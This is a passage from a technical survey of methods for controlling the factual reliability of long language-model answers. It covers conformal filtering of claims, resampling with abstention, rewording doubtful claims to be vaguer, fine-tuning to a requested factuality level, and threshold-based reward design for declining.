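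| Step | Claim | Rests on | Risk | Ordinary deletion | Deletion along the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slope = −3/2 | – | 0.1 | kept | kept |
| 2 | slope = −9/(*p*−2) | – | 0.4 | removed | removed |
| 3 | −3/2 = −9/(*p*−2) | 1, 2 | 0.2 | kept | removed |
| 4 | *p* = 8 | 3 | 0.2 | kept | removed |
| 5 | slope = (*q*+5)/11 | – | 0.1 | kept | kept |
| 6 | (*q*+5)/11 = −3/2 | 1, 5 | 0.2 | kept | kept |
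| 7 | *q* = −16.5 (false) | 6 | 0.6 | removed | removed |
| 8 | *p* + *q* = −8.5 (false) | 4, 7 | 0.7 | removed | removed |

At a threshold of 0.4, step 2 passes, which brings back steps 3 and 4. A solution with *n* claims can produce at most *n* + 1 different filtered versions, from the empty one to the full text. For each calibration problem, the researchers find how far the threshold can rise before a version breaks the standard, then use the previous section's ranking method to choose a common threshold. Under the no-error reading, the guarantee is that over many problems, at least the requested proportion of filtered solutions are coherent and free of errors.

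The risk scores come from Mohri and Hashimoto's recurrence count. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried averaging a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it. This would lower step 2's risk from 0.4 to 0.3, because most of the steps that depend on it have lower risk scores. The averaged score worked better at the strictest levels, where it still kept at least 40% of the claims.

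They tested the method on GPT-4 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, reusing Mohri and Hashimoto's examples. At a requested level of 90%, it kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85%, it kept nearly 90%. Ordinary deletion fell short of the requested levels when people judged its output for coherence as well as truth. A simpler repair, which runs ordinary deletion and then removes claims left without support, overshot the requested level, deleting more claims than necessary.

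A developer could avoid drawing graphs by assuming that each step depends on all the steps before it. On MATH, this method kept fewer claims at most reliability levels, because one doubtful step removes everything after it. It did better on FELM, a set of reasoning problems in words, whose solutions seem more linear.

Coherent solutions and those produced by ordinary deletion were equally complete. At the 90% level, 64% of the error-free outputs from either method contained a correct final answer. But the coherent solutions were more useful as a starting point. When the researchers gave a filtered solution back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% for solutions filtered along the graph at the 95% level, but only to 26% for ordinary deletion. At the 85% level, the rates were 14% and 19%. The guarantee for the filtered version doesn't cover the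 completed solutions, because they contain new text.

The approach depends on a sensible graph. The researchers calibrated with a less laborious kind of labelling, in which people judged each claim assuming that the claims it rests on are true, and the researchers used the graph to work out the rest. On MATH, the resulting thresholds met the requested levels when people judged whole filtered solutions directly. On FELM, the results somewhat missed the requested levels, and without direct judgements the team could not tell whether the graphs were the cause. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies the idea to scientific text, reports that graphs from Claude meet a similar requirement, so the method isn't limited to one company's model.

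For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops. This is unsurprising, since a chemist's place of birth doesn't follow from her profession. Coherent factuality is a method for reasoning, and it adds nothing to ordinary deletion on lists of separate facts.

### Sampling complete answers

Deletion can only shorten a single draft, but a model that makes a mistake in one solution may solve the same problem correctly on the next attempt. Emmenegger and colleagues take advantage of this with conformal posterior sampling, which draws several complete answers and returns one that scores well enough.

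A second model reads each answer claim by claim and estimates the probability that the claim is correct, assuming all the earlier ones are correct. The product of these estimates is the answer's score, so an answer with claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98 scores 0.84. The program discards answers below a cut-off and picks at random from the others.

Unlike the multiplication in the first section, this doesn't assume independent errors, because each estimate is conditional on the earlier claims. If the estimates were perfect, a user who wanted at least a 0.8 chance of an answer without errors could get it with a cut-off of 0.8. They are far from perfect, so Emmenegger and colleagues use a calibration set to choose the cut-off.

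Calibration can fail on questions the model knows little about, because every candidate answer may score below the cut-off, leaving the program nothing to choose from. Ordinary deletion avoids this problem because it can always return an empty answer. The researchers therefore add "I don't know" to the candidates for every question and give it a score of 1, so that it always passes.

In the experiments, this option has a weight of 0.1 and the sampled answers share the remaining 0.9. With 20 samples, each has a weight of 0.045. If all 20 pass the cut-off, the program declines 10% of the time. If only two pass, it declines with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, and if none pass it always declines. In general, if *a* of the *M* sampled answers pass, *w* of those contain a false claim, and β is the weight of the abstention, the chance of returning an answer with an error is

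$$\frac{(1-\beta)\,w/M}{\beta+(1-\beta)\,a/M}.$$

Raising the cut-off can temporarily increase the risk. Suppose two answers pass, a correct one that scores 0.6 and a faulty one that scores 0.7. The risk is 0.045/0.19, or 24%. A cut-off of 0.65 removes the correct answer, and the risk rises to 0.045/0.145, or 31%. The method therefore assigns each calibration question the highest risk it has at the current cut-off or any stricter one. It then chooses the lowest cut-off at which these risks, plus 1 for the new question, average at most α over all *n* + 1 questions. Adding 1 means assuming the new question is certain to go wrong, which makes little difference when the calibration set is large.

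This guarantee follows the no-error reading and counts an abstention as free of errors. It covers a program that draws the same number of answers as in calibration and chooses among them with these weights. If a product instead keeps drawing until an answer passes, the guarantee is only approximate. In a simulation with a limit of 50 draws, weights of 0.1 and 0.2 met the requested levels even when the researchers counted every search that found no passing answer as an error. With that scoring, smaller weights fell short at high levels. When the program instead abstained after the 50th failure, every weight they tried met the requested levels.

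Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 682 people and other entities and on 500 MATH problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 answers to each, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them, with access to the Wikipedia article for the biographies. Each of ten random splits used 50 questions for testing and the rest for calibration. The calibration set for biographies therefore required labelling more than 12,000 answers, which few developers could do by hand.

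Both this sampling method and Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion method met the requested levels, so they have to be compared on how useful their answers were. On MATH, the evidence favours sampling. Once the requested level reached 0.6, deletion left a very high share of solutions without a correct final answer. The share was far lower for sampling, even with every abstention counted as incomplete. Among the problems that sampling did answer, the share with a correct final answer rose with the requested level.

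GPT-5.4 rated each biography from 1 to 5 for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. As the required reliability level rose, scores fell less for biographies produced by sampling than for those trimmed by deletion, mainly in completeness and helpfulness. But when abstentions were included in the average, sampling scored lower than deletion, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography higher than a statement that the system didn't know the person.

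Neither average shows which method is better for biographies. Comparing only the answers given favors sampling, because sampling declines the hard questions and answers the easy ones in full, while deletion removes some claims from most answers. The overall average favors deletion, because one of the three ratings measured whether the text covers the most important facts about the person, and an abstention is bound to score badly on that. The researchers say that the value of an abstention depends on the use, and that human ratings are still needed. A user who asked for 0.95 because an error would be serious may well value a refusal more than this judge did.

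The biographies that resampling returned were also slightly less likely to be error-free than those from deletion. Resampling can only pick out a correct answer if the model sometimes writes one, and for an obscure person all 20 biographies may contain a mistake. Some of these flawed biographies pass the cut-off, and abstentions elsewhere offset them in the average. As with empty answers after deletion, a developer should check reliability separately among the answers that users receive.

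### Making a doubtful claim vaguer

Both methods so far keep or reject a claim as the model wrote it, but a less precise version would often be reliable enough. The chemist's biography in the first section contained two dates with a confidence of 0.7. Suppose one of them is her date of birth, 14 March 1893, and the calibrated probability is 0.85 for the year and 0.95 for the decade. Deletion would remove the date of birth whether the user requires 0.8 or 0.9 for each claim. With rewording, the program can give the year at 0.8 and say that she was born in the 1890s at 0.9.

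Making a claim vaguer removes detail but can't make it less likely to be true, because anyone born on 14 March 1893 was also born in 1893 and in the 1890s.

For dates, a program could find the vaguer versions by rule. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) proposes a method for any short answer. Llama 3 8B answers each question 100 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning and counts the answers in each group. For the chemist, 70 answers might give 14 March 1893, 15 might give other dates in that year, 10 might give other years in the 1890s, and 5 might give dates outside that decade.

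The procedure starts with the most common answer and builds larger and larger sets by adding the answers closest to it in meaning, even if others are more common, because a scattered set would be hard to describe in a natural phrase. For example, if the model's most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, 2019 joins the set before 2016. At chosen sizes (20 of the 100 answers, then 30, and so on), GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. The prompt presents the set as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken, because otherwise GPT-4o tended to ignore answers it could identify as false.

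The number of sampled answers that a claim must cover is then the setting to calibrate. This number isn't a probability of being correct, because the samples can share a mistake. Jiang and colleagues test candidate settings on labelled questions and keep those that meet the requested accuracy with high statistical confidence. They use Learn-then-Test, which still works if covering more answers sometimes makes a claim less accurate, as can happen when GPT-4o words it badly.

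On held-out questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer. Accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the claims were little vaguer than the promised level required. Asking Llama directly to make a claim vaguer until it reached a given confidence worked poorly, because the model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever the confidence level.

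The accuracy figures need careful interpretation, however, because the grader accepts any true generalisation. For the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, it is told to count "Somebody wrote it" as consistent with the right answer. Jiang and colleagues note that a small model with their method is more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which gets 38% right, but GPT-4o had to give the precise answer. Their only measure of lost specificity is the number of sampled answers a claim has to cover, which doesn't show how much the user still learns. A claim that covers 90 answers might name a decade for one question and give almost no information for another.

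Some of their rewritten claims went badly wrong. The team trained Llama 3 8B on the SimpleQA and Natural Questions data to reword single claims from biographies. The model correctly left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level and reduced one man's birthday to the year 1994. At the next level, however, the same birthday became "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". A cricketer's ten one-day internationals became "a positive integer". For another person, the model wrote that no information about the birth date was available, which is a new and possibly false claim rather than a vaguer version of the date.

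### Selective abstraction in long answers

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proposes a more controlled procedure for long answers, called selective abstraction. The model splits its answer into atomic claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions, changing one detail at a time. For example, a full date becomes the month and year, then the year, the decade and finally the century. The model also rates its confidence in each version, and is told never to rate a vaguer version lower than the original claim. The program selects the most precise version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none, and the model turns the result back into prose.

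Allowing only one change at a time seems to prevent most of the strange rewrites. The researchers checked 582 steps by hand, and in 96% of them the new version followed from the previous one and was less specific. They also report that the final rewriting into prose preserved most of the selected content. This partly addresses the worry about repairs, but it doesn't show how much new content the rewriting added.

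Selective abstraction was compared with deletion on 183 biographies and 76 questions on other subjects, using five models including GPT-5.2. Each method was scored by the area under a curve plotting the share of false claims against the amount of information kept, so a smaller area is better. Selective abstraction reduced the area by 21% on average for biographies and by 13% for the other questions. It also beat a version in which the model rewrote doubtful claims freely instead of following a series of steps, by 7% for biographies and 8% for the other questions. A single prompt that stated the threshold and asked the model to revise its own answer didn't produce a useful trade-off between accuracy and information kept.

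Part of the gain over deletion may come from how the study counts errors. An answer with 20 vague claims can give as much information as one with ten precise claims. If each answer contains one false claim, the error rate is 5% for the first and 10% for the second. Under the no-error reading, the two answers would be equally bad.

A high threshold doesn't guarantee high reliability either. In one example, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which Wikipedia supported only 30% of the claims. At a threshold of 75%, the supported share rose to 62% and the text kept 68% of its information. At a threshold of 98%, the supported share was 83%, still far below the threshold, and the text kept only 18% of its information. That version ended with the vague statement that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

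The researchers let users set a target for the share of false claims, averaged over answers, and use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the share near that target. In repeated tests that used 30% of the questions for calibration, the error rates were close to the target, with some variation between runs. Replacing claims with vaguer versions still requires a good confidence score. For gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.74, while P(True) scored 0.35, which is worse than guessing, although it had done well on short questions in other models.

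### Removed, vague or marked

A system can also keep doubtful claims and mark them with a highlight or a word such as "possibly". If it marks exactly the claims that conformal filtering would delete, the guarantee still holds for the unmarked claims, because these are the claims that filtering would keep. The user still sees every claim and can look up the marked ones. But the answer as a whole no longer meets the requested reliability level, so marking works only if readers treat the marked claims as less reliable.

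Jiang and colleagues doubt that expressing uncertainty in words is clear enough. Readers may disagree about what "likely" means, and "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe the model's confidence or how often such answers are right. Hedged claims are also awkward for programs that use the answer. A vaguer claim such as "born in the 1890s" avoids both problems, but the reader can't tell whether the system lacked the exact date or left it out for brevity. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* recommends telling users in high-stakes settings when the system has made a claim vaguer.

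These studies provide little evidence about what readers prefer. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the unedited ones, by a margin that varied with the model that wrote them. This seems to conflict with Yaniv and Foster's finding that most people chose a narrow wrong estimate over a wide correct one. The results may differ because a long answer keeps many precise claims even after the doubtful ones become vague. Because the judges compared vaguer answers with unedited ones, their preferences don't show whether people would rather have the doubtful claims deleted or highlighted. Emmenegger and colleagues used only a model as judge, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues left human tests of readability to later work. A developer choosing between removing, rewording and marking doubtful claims should therefore show users all three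 versions of the same answers, and test both which version they prefer and whether they rely on the false claims.

### Choosing by task

Making a claim vaguer works for facts with a natural scale, such as dates, places and quantities, if the coarser value is still useful. A decade is enough for someone who wants to place a chemist in her period. But a nurse can't use a dose of "some milligrams", and a lawyer can't look up "a case from the 1980s", so it is better for the model to decline those questions. Other claims have no useful step between the full claim and deletion. For example, "she won the Davy Medal" can become "she won an award", but if the model may have invented the prize altogether, the vaguer claim is hardly safer, and deleting it is simpler.

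For mathematics and other reasoning, the choice between deletion and sampling depends on whether the user can use an incomplete solution. Deletion along the graph suits a student who is stuck, or a model that will continue the work, because either can use the sound part of a solution. Sampling is better for someone who needs the final result, as long as the model solves such problems at least some of the time and the developer can pay for 20 attempts per question.

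Biographies and similar answers rarely need a graph, and improving them by sampling takes a lot of computation if the model makes some mistake in nearly every draft. Rewording doubtful claims where a less precise value exists and deleting the rest will usually keep more information. If reliability means that the whole answer contains no errors, even a reworded biography has to be short at high reliability levels.

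## Fine-tuning a model to write long answers at a requested level

Deleting, resampling and rewording claims all take extra computation for every question. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, does most of the computation before the model reaches users. The user still writes a level into the prompt, but the model has been trained on thousands of examples of what each level means. Gong and colleagues tried this in *Factuality on Demand*, where they call the task Factuality-Controlled Generation. They use the share reading, so an answer meets a level *c* if at least that fraction of its claims is correct.

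Earlier researchers had trained models to be more factual without giving users a setting, or had given users settings for other qualities, such as humour.

### Training towards a fixed degree of factuality

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. For each person, they compared all 45 possible pairs of biographies and treated the higher-scoring one in each pair as the better answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

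In biographies of 59 new people, Llama 2 trained this way averaged 17.1 correct claims and 2.0 false ones, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers. The share of correct claims rose from 70% to 90%, and unlike deletion, the training also increased the number of correct claims. Human checkers confirmed a gain for the older Llama 1, from 58% to 85%, but the automatic scorer overestimated the share for both versions of that model, at 67% and 92%.

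A user of this model can't choose the level, so a novelist and a doctor get equally cautious text.

The results of later methods of this kind have been hard to confirm. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of them, not including Tian and colleagues' method, and could not fully reproduce any. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and compared the results on common tests. No method clearly beat the original model, apart from one that scored well by writing single sentences and another that gained less than 2 points on a combined measure. One method's reward counted every supported claim, so a model could increase its reward by adding true but irrelevant statements to a biography.

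The reproductions used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each model only once, so the methods might do better at full scale. Still, the results are a reason to be careful with factuality gains that one team has measured on its own test, including those reported for Factuality-Controlled Generation.

### Training on labelled answers

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) let users set several attributes of an answer at once. They trained one model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, and used it to label nearly 400,000 conversations. They then trained a second model to write each answer from the question and the answer's labels. A user could ask the second model for an answer with a humour of 9 and a toxicity of 0.

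The last step of their training partly corrects the model's errors in interpreting the quality labels. The researchers prompted the model for answers with a quality of 9, scored them with the rating model, and trained the model again on those answers, labeled with their actual scores. For example, an answer written for a 9 but scored as a 6 became a training example of a 6.

The seven attributes did not include factuality, and a 9 meant only the top of a rating scale. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly make answers follow the requested values. Its revised version samples several answers and adds a training term that pulls the model towards those that fit the requested values better. Researchers still use the original format for comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with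 a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels before each question.

### How Gong and colleagues build their examples

Factuality-Controlled Generation also trains on labelled answers, but each label is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, which anyone can check. The researchers edit each answer to produce a version for each level, rather than labelling the answers as they are.

The model first answers a question without any restriction. The pipeline splits the answer into atomic claims and records the probability the model assigns to "True" for each one, which is the P(True) score from an earlier section. It then checks the claims against Wikipedia. If the share of supported claims is below the requested level *c*, it deletes the claim with the lowest probability and repeats this until the share reaches *c*. It merges the remaining claims into a text, which becomes the target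 answer for that question at that level. The pipeline does this for levels from 0.1 to 1.0.

Suppose the model writes six claims about an invented botanist. The table lists them from the most to the least confident. The last column gives the share of kept claims that are correct if the pipeline keeps only that row's claim and those above it.

| Claim | Probability of "True" | Supported by Wikipedia | Share correct down to this claim |
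|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.98 | yes | 1 of 1 = 1.00 |
| She was Scottish | 0.93 | yes | 2 of 2 = 1.00 |
| She studied in Edinburgh | 0.85 | no | 2 of 3 = 0.67 |
| She catalogued mosses | 0.74 | yes | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.60 | yes | 4 of 5 = 0.80 |
| She won a medal | 0.45 | no | 4 of 6 = 0.67 |

The full draft has a share of 0.67, so the pipeline uses it as the example for every level from 0.1 to 0.6. For 0.7, it deletes the claim about the medal, which raises the share to 0.80, so it also uses the remaining five claims for 0.8. For 0.9, it deletes the claims about the medal, the year of birth and the mosses, but the share is 0.67. It then deletes the claim about Edinburgh, leaving "She was a Scottish botanist", which it also uses for 1.0. The ten examples contain three different texts.

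The pipeline deletes claims in order of the model's confidence, least confident first, and uses Wikipedia only to decide when to stop. The year and the mosses are true, and the pipeline deletes them at 0.9 only because the model was more confident about Edinburgh. If the pipeline also used Wikipedia to choose which claims to delete, the example for 1.0 could keep four claims instead of two. But the trained model has to write its answers without Wikipedia, and its own confidence gives it no reason to omit Edinburgh and keep the mosses. Deleting by confidence gives it a pattern it has some chance of learning.

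Some questions have no training example at the higher levels. If the botanist had really been a zoologist, the first claim would be false and the shares down the column would be 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.50. No cut would reach 0.7, so the pipeline would drop this question at levels of 0.7 and above. The right response at those levels would be "I don't know", but the training data contains no examples of that response.

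A rough calculation suggests that this happens often. The training set covers 450 people and other entities, so one question for each at ten levels would give 4,500 examples. It has 3,302, about 27% fewer. If dropped questions account for the difference, the missing examples are mostly at high levels, because a question that can't reach one level can't reach a higher one either. They also come from questions on which the model was confidently wrong, which is when a user who asked for high reliability would most need it to decline.

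Deleting as little as possible also leaves no safety margin. The botanist's text for 0.8 has a share of exactly 0.80, so a model that imitates it but adds one false claim will miss the level. A developer could leave room for such mistakes by training the model to respond to a request for 0.8 with texts that reach 0.9, but the answers would be shorter.

### What the training achieved

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 183 new entities. They compared it with the original model under two conditions, with no mention of reliability and with the level stated in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met each level. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

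| Requested level | Original model, no control | Original model, level in prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.9% (29) | 14.8% (27) | 18.7% (34) |
| 0.9 | 5.5% (10) | 3.8% (7) | 12.6% (23) |
| 1.0 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 23.6% (43) |

All the percentages fit whole numbers of outputs out of 182, but not out of 183, so one test entity seems to be missing from the results. For example, 34 out of 183 would round to 18.6%. The paper's reported improvements over the model with no control, 17.2% at 0.8 and 130% at 0.9, also match these counts, with ratios of 34 to 29 and 23 to 10.

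At 0.8, the gain is therefore only five outputs. If training had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, by a standard approximation that treats the two sets of outputs as independent. At 0.9, the gain of 13 outputs would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The rise from none to 43 at the strictest level is far too large to be chance. (The same people appear in both sets, so a test on matched pairs would be more exact, but it would need the result for each person.)

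The prompted model did slightly worse than the one with no control. Gong and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that the instruction may have confused the model. But the difference is only two outputs at 0.8 and three at 0.9, so the safest conclusion is that the prompt had no visible effect. Similarly, the number in the prompt had little effect on the small models in Moon's experiments.

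The fine-tuned model met the requested level more often at 1.0 than at 0.9, although 1.0 is harder to meet. Every output that meets 1.0 also meets 0.9, so requesting 1.0 produced at least 43 outputs that met 0.9, while requesting 0.9 produced only 23. A user who wants 0.9 would therefore do better to request 1.0. The same may be true of a user who wants 0.8, since requesting 0.8 produced only 34 outputs that met it. Chance could explain this smaller gap, however. Answers would probably be shorter at the higher setting.

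The model missed the requested level in 76% of cases at its best setting, 81% at 0.8, and 87% at 0.9. At 0.8, its answers probably fell short on average, rather than just scattering around the requested level. Only 18.7% of outputs had a share of at least 0.8, so the average could reach 0.8 only if nearly all the others fell just short of it.

The fine-tuned model did learn to give more reliable answers at higher requested levels, however. Gong and colleagues plot the average share of correct claims against the requested level. The share rises steadily for the fine-tuned model, while neither version of the original model improves consistently. The actual shares don't match the requested levels, but a developer could measure the share at each setting and relabel the settings accordingly, as with miscalibrated confidence scores. Relabelling still could not give most users an answer that meets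 0.9 unless many of the outputs at the top setting narrowly missed 1.0.

### How far Wikipedia distorts the results

The researchers used Wikipedia both to build the training examples and to grade the outputs, so a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts as false. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported.

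Some of the outputs scored as missing the requested level may therefore have met it. The error affects all three columns of the table, so the comparison between the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. The error also affects training. If the botanist did study in Edinburgh but her article omits it, the pipeline deletes three true claims to reach 0.9, when deleting the claim about the medal would have been enough. A model trained on many such examples will learn to leave out more than it needs to.

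Other measurement choices also affect the results. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, and Amatya and colleagues both tested the same untrained Llama model on biographies with the same automatic scorer, VeriScore. Liu and Wang report that 46% of its claims were correct, while Amatya and colleagues report 35%. This 11-point difference for an unchanged model is larger than the gain Gong and colleagues report at either 0.8 or 0.9, so adherence rates from different papers can't be compared directly.

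### The wording of the prompt

Gong and colleagues prompt the model for information in which it has a given confidence, but they grade its answer by the share of claims that are correct. In the botanist's biography, a model that followed the prompt literally at 0.8 would keep the three claims with a probability of at least 0.8 (botanist, Scottish and Edinburgh). The training example for 0.8 keeps five claims, including the year of birth, which has a probability of 0.60. Training therefore teaches the model to include claims that the prompt tells it to leave out.

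With calibrated confidence, the per-claim reading is stricter than the share reading, so this mismatch doesn't explain the prompted model's failure. A prompt such as "at least 80% of your claims should be correct" would state the share reading, which is what the examples show. It is easy to test whether this prompt would improve adherence, because only the instruction in the training data has to change.

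### Training or filtering

Gong and colleagues argue that a trained model can write a better answer than one that only receives an instruction. When the requested level was 1.0, the fine-tuned model sometimes wrote a text with no unsupported claims, which the original model never did. They say it does this by rephrasing or by including only high-confidence facts. It also gave more information at the same level of factuality, though they say the gap is not large because both approaches use a similar kind of filtering.

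The experiment doesn't settle whether training is better than filtering, because the baseline with the level in the prompt isn't a real filter. A fairer baseline would be the procedure that built the training examples, with a threshold on P(True) in place of Wikipedia. For the botanist, a threshold of 0.9 would keep the first two claims, as the training example does. With a calibration set, such a filter could also offer the conformal guarantee described earlier, and a developer could change its threshold without retraining the model.

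The fine-tuned model needs less computation than a filter because it writes its answer once. A filter has to split each answer, score every claim and merge the ones it keeps, so the botanist's six claims would need at least six short extra calls. For a product that answers millions of questions a day, that saving could be worth some loss of accuracy, but Gong and colleagues' results don't show how large the loss would be.

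The comparison also doesn't rule out length as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that shorter biographies tend to be more accurate, so some of the 43 fully supported outputs may be fully supported only because they are short. Asking the original model for a two-sentence biography would show how much of the gain remains once length is accounted for.

The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only biographies, only in English and only on one mid-sized model. They suggest trying larger models and other tasks, and adding other kinds of editing to the examples. One option, the rewording described in the previous section, could teach the model to be vague where it is unsure.

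### Larger models and other subjects

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) offers some evidence on both points. The researchers trained four models with up to 70 billion parameters on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming. Like Gong and colleagues, they edited each model's own answers, because fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it make up more, which earlier studies support.

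For biographies, their pipeline instead uses a larger model to compare each claim with the person's Wikipedia article, then deletes every claim judged false, however confident the writing model was. In the botanist example, it would delete the claims about Edinburgh and the medal and keep the other four. For the other subjects, where each step depends on earlier ones, the pipeline cuts the answer off at the first mistake and adds "Unsure from here". If nothing in an answer is correct, that phrase replaces the whole answer, so this model does learn to decline.

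The researchers controlled how cautious a model became by sampling five answers to each training question and editing the best, second-best or third-best. A weaker draft has fewer correct claims to keep, so a model trained on weaker drafts learns to say less. At the most cautious setting, Llama 3 70B trained on all four subjects gave answers in which 87% of the statements or steps were correct on average, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. But it supplied only 25% of what a full answer needed, about half as much as it did after standard fine-tuning.

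This study also included the kind of length control that Gong and colleagues' experiment lacked. The researchers trained models on answers with a random number of statements cut from the end, so that the average length matched that of the HALT answers. HALT still scored higher in most cases on a measure that combines correctness and completeness. Its advantage therefore doesn't come from brevity alone, which makes it more plausible that Gong and colleagues' models also learned more than brevity.

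HALT is more limited as a control for users, however. Each setting needs its own trained model, and the researchers suggest a single adaptive model as a future improvement. HALT's settings also don't correspond to a level of reliability, because choosing the third-best of five drafts doesn't show what share of the claims will be correct. Gong and colleagues' method uses one model and puts a number with a defined meaning in the prompt, but they have tested it only at a tenth of the model size.

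*Conditioned Language Policy* describes another way to avoid training several models. The method uses rewards to train one model that can trade off conflicting objectives, such as creativity and safety, as the user prefers. A developer could use factuality and informativeness as the objectives and let users set the balance. But a weight of 0.8 on factuality sets only its importance relative to informativeness, not the share of claims that will be correct, so the developer would have to measure that share at each weight before showing users a number.

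### Training the confidence and leaving the threshold outside

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, instead trains the model to write a list of atomic claims with a confidence for each. When the model is used, a program keeps the claims whose confidence is at least the level the user sets, and a prompt turns them into an answer that shows the confidence next to each claim. This is the per-claim reading, and the model doesn't have to interpret the user's number.

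Training has to improve both the claims and the confidence scores, not one at the expense of the other. When Liu and Wang rewarded both at once, the model learned to write more correct claims, but it also learned to be confident about nearly everything. About 95% of its scores were above 0.9, so a user's threshold would hardly have changed its answers.

They therefore trained the model's confidence first. They checked the claims in lists the model had written, then had a larger model correct the confidence scores and the reasoning behind them without changing the claims. The original and corrected versions of each list differed only in confidence, and they used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected one. In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the claims. They excluded the confidence scores from this stage's training signal to avoid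 undoing the earlier confidence training.

For a list in the right form, the reward in the last stage is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p-\epsilon$ on average, so it is worth including only if $p$ is above $\epsilon$. Liu and Wang mainly use an $\epsilon$ of 0.6, which in effect builds a per-claim level of 0.6 into the model. The user can then raise the level with the threshold, but can't recover claims that the training taught the model to leave out. With an $\epsilon$ of 1, no claim could ever add to the reward, and the model became too cautious.

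The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, with biographies and two sets of broader factual questions. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 46% to 66%, and most of the rise came during confidence training. On the broader questions in LongFact, it rose from 75% to 90%. Raising the threshold made answers more accurate but left out more of the expected facts, and it required no new training. The method also improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, though only 25% of that model's biography claims were correct after training.

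The trained model writes its own list of claims, while VeriScore extracts the claims from the original model's prose. These two methods may split the same information into claims differently, so the two models' accuracy figures may not be directly comparable.

The confidence scores are also not very accurate. On biographies, they differed from the observed accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and their AUROC was 0.68, slightly lower than that of the original model's token probabilities. A developer can use a calibration set to correct the scores' values but not their ranking of claims, so a strict level will still remove many true claims.

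*Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason at length before they answer. The model explores freely while reasoning, estimates how reliable each step is, and includes only the reliable content in its final answer. As in the Edinburgh example, a false claim still appears in the answer if the model is confident about it.

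## Training a model to answer or decline at a stated threshold

In Liu and Wang's method, a program compares a confidence score with the user's number. For questions with one short answer, several researchers have tried to train the model to make the comparison itself, so that it reads the stated threshold *t* in the prompt and either answers or says that it doesn't know. A model that did this well would need no separate confidence score, calibration set or filtering program.

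Most methods for training a model to answer or decline at a stated threshold use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each practice question several times, a checker scores every attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct answers, so the model learns to guess instead of declining.

### The reward and its size near 1

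To teach a model to follow any threshold, the developer draws a new threshold *t* for each practice question, writes it into the prompt and scores the reply by Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Because *t* varies, the model can reach the highest score only by using *t* to decide whether to answer.

Thresholds near 1 cause trouble because their penalties are so large. The same weights serve every threshold, so one error at 0.99, where the penalty is 99 points, can change the model as much as 99 errors at 0.5. If *t* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is infinite. The average is about 1.6 if the draws stop at 0.9 and 3.7 if they stop at 0.99, and it keeps growing as the limit approaches 1. A few draws near 1 can then dominate training.

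Multiplying every reward by $1-t$ solves this. A correct answer now earns $1-t$, an error earns $-t$, and declining still earns 0. If *p* is the probability of being right, the average reward for answering is

$$p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t=p-t,$$

so the break-even point is still *p* = *t*. The table compares the two versions for a question that the model has an 80% chance of getting right.

| *t* | Original reward: correct / error | Average for answering | Bounded reward: correct / error | Average for answering |
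|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 1 / −3 | 0.2 | 0.25 / −0.75 | 0.05 |
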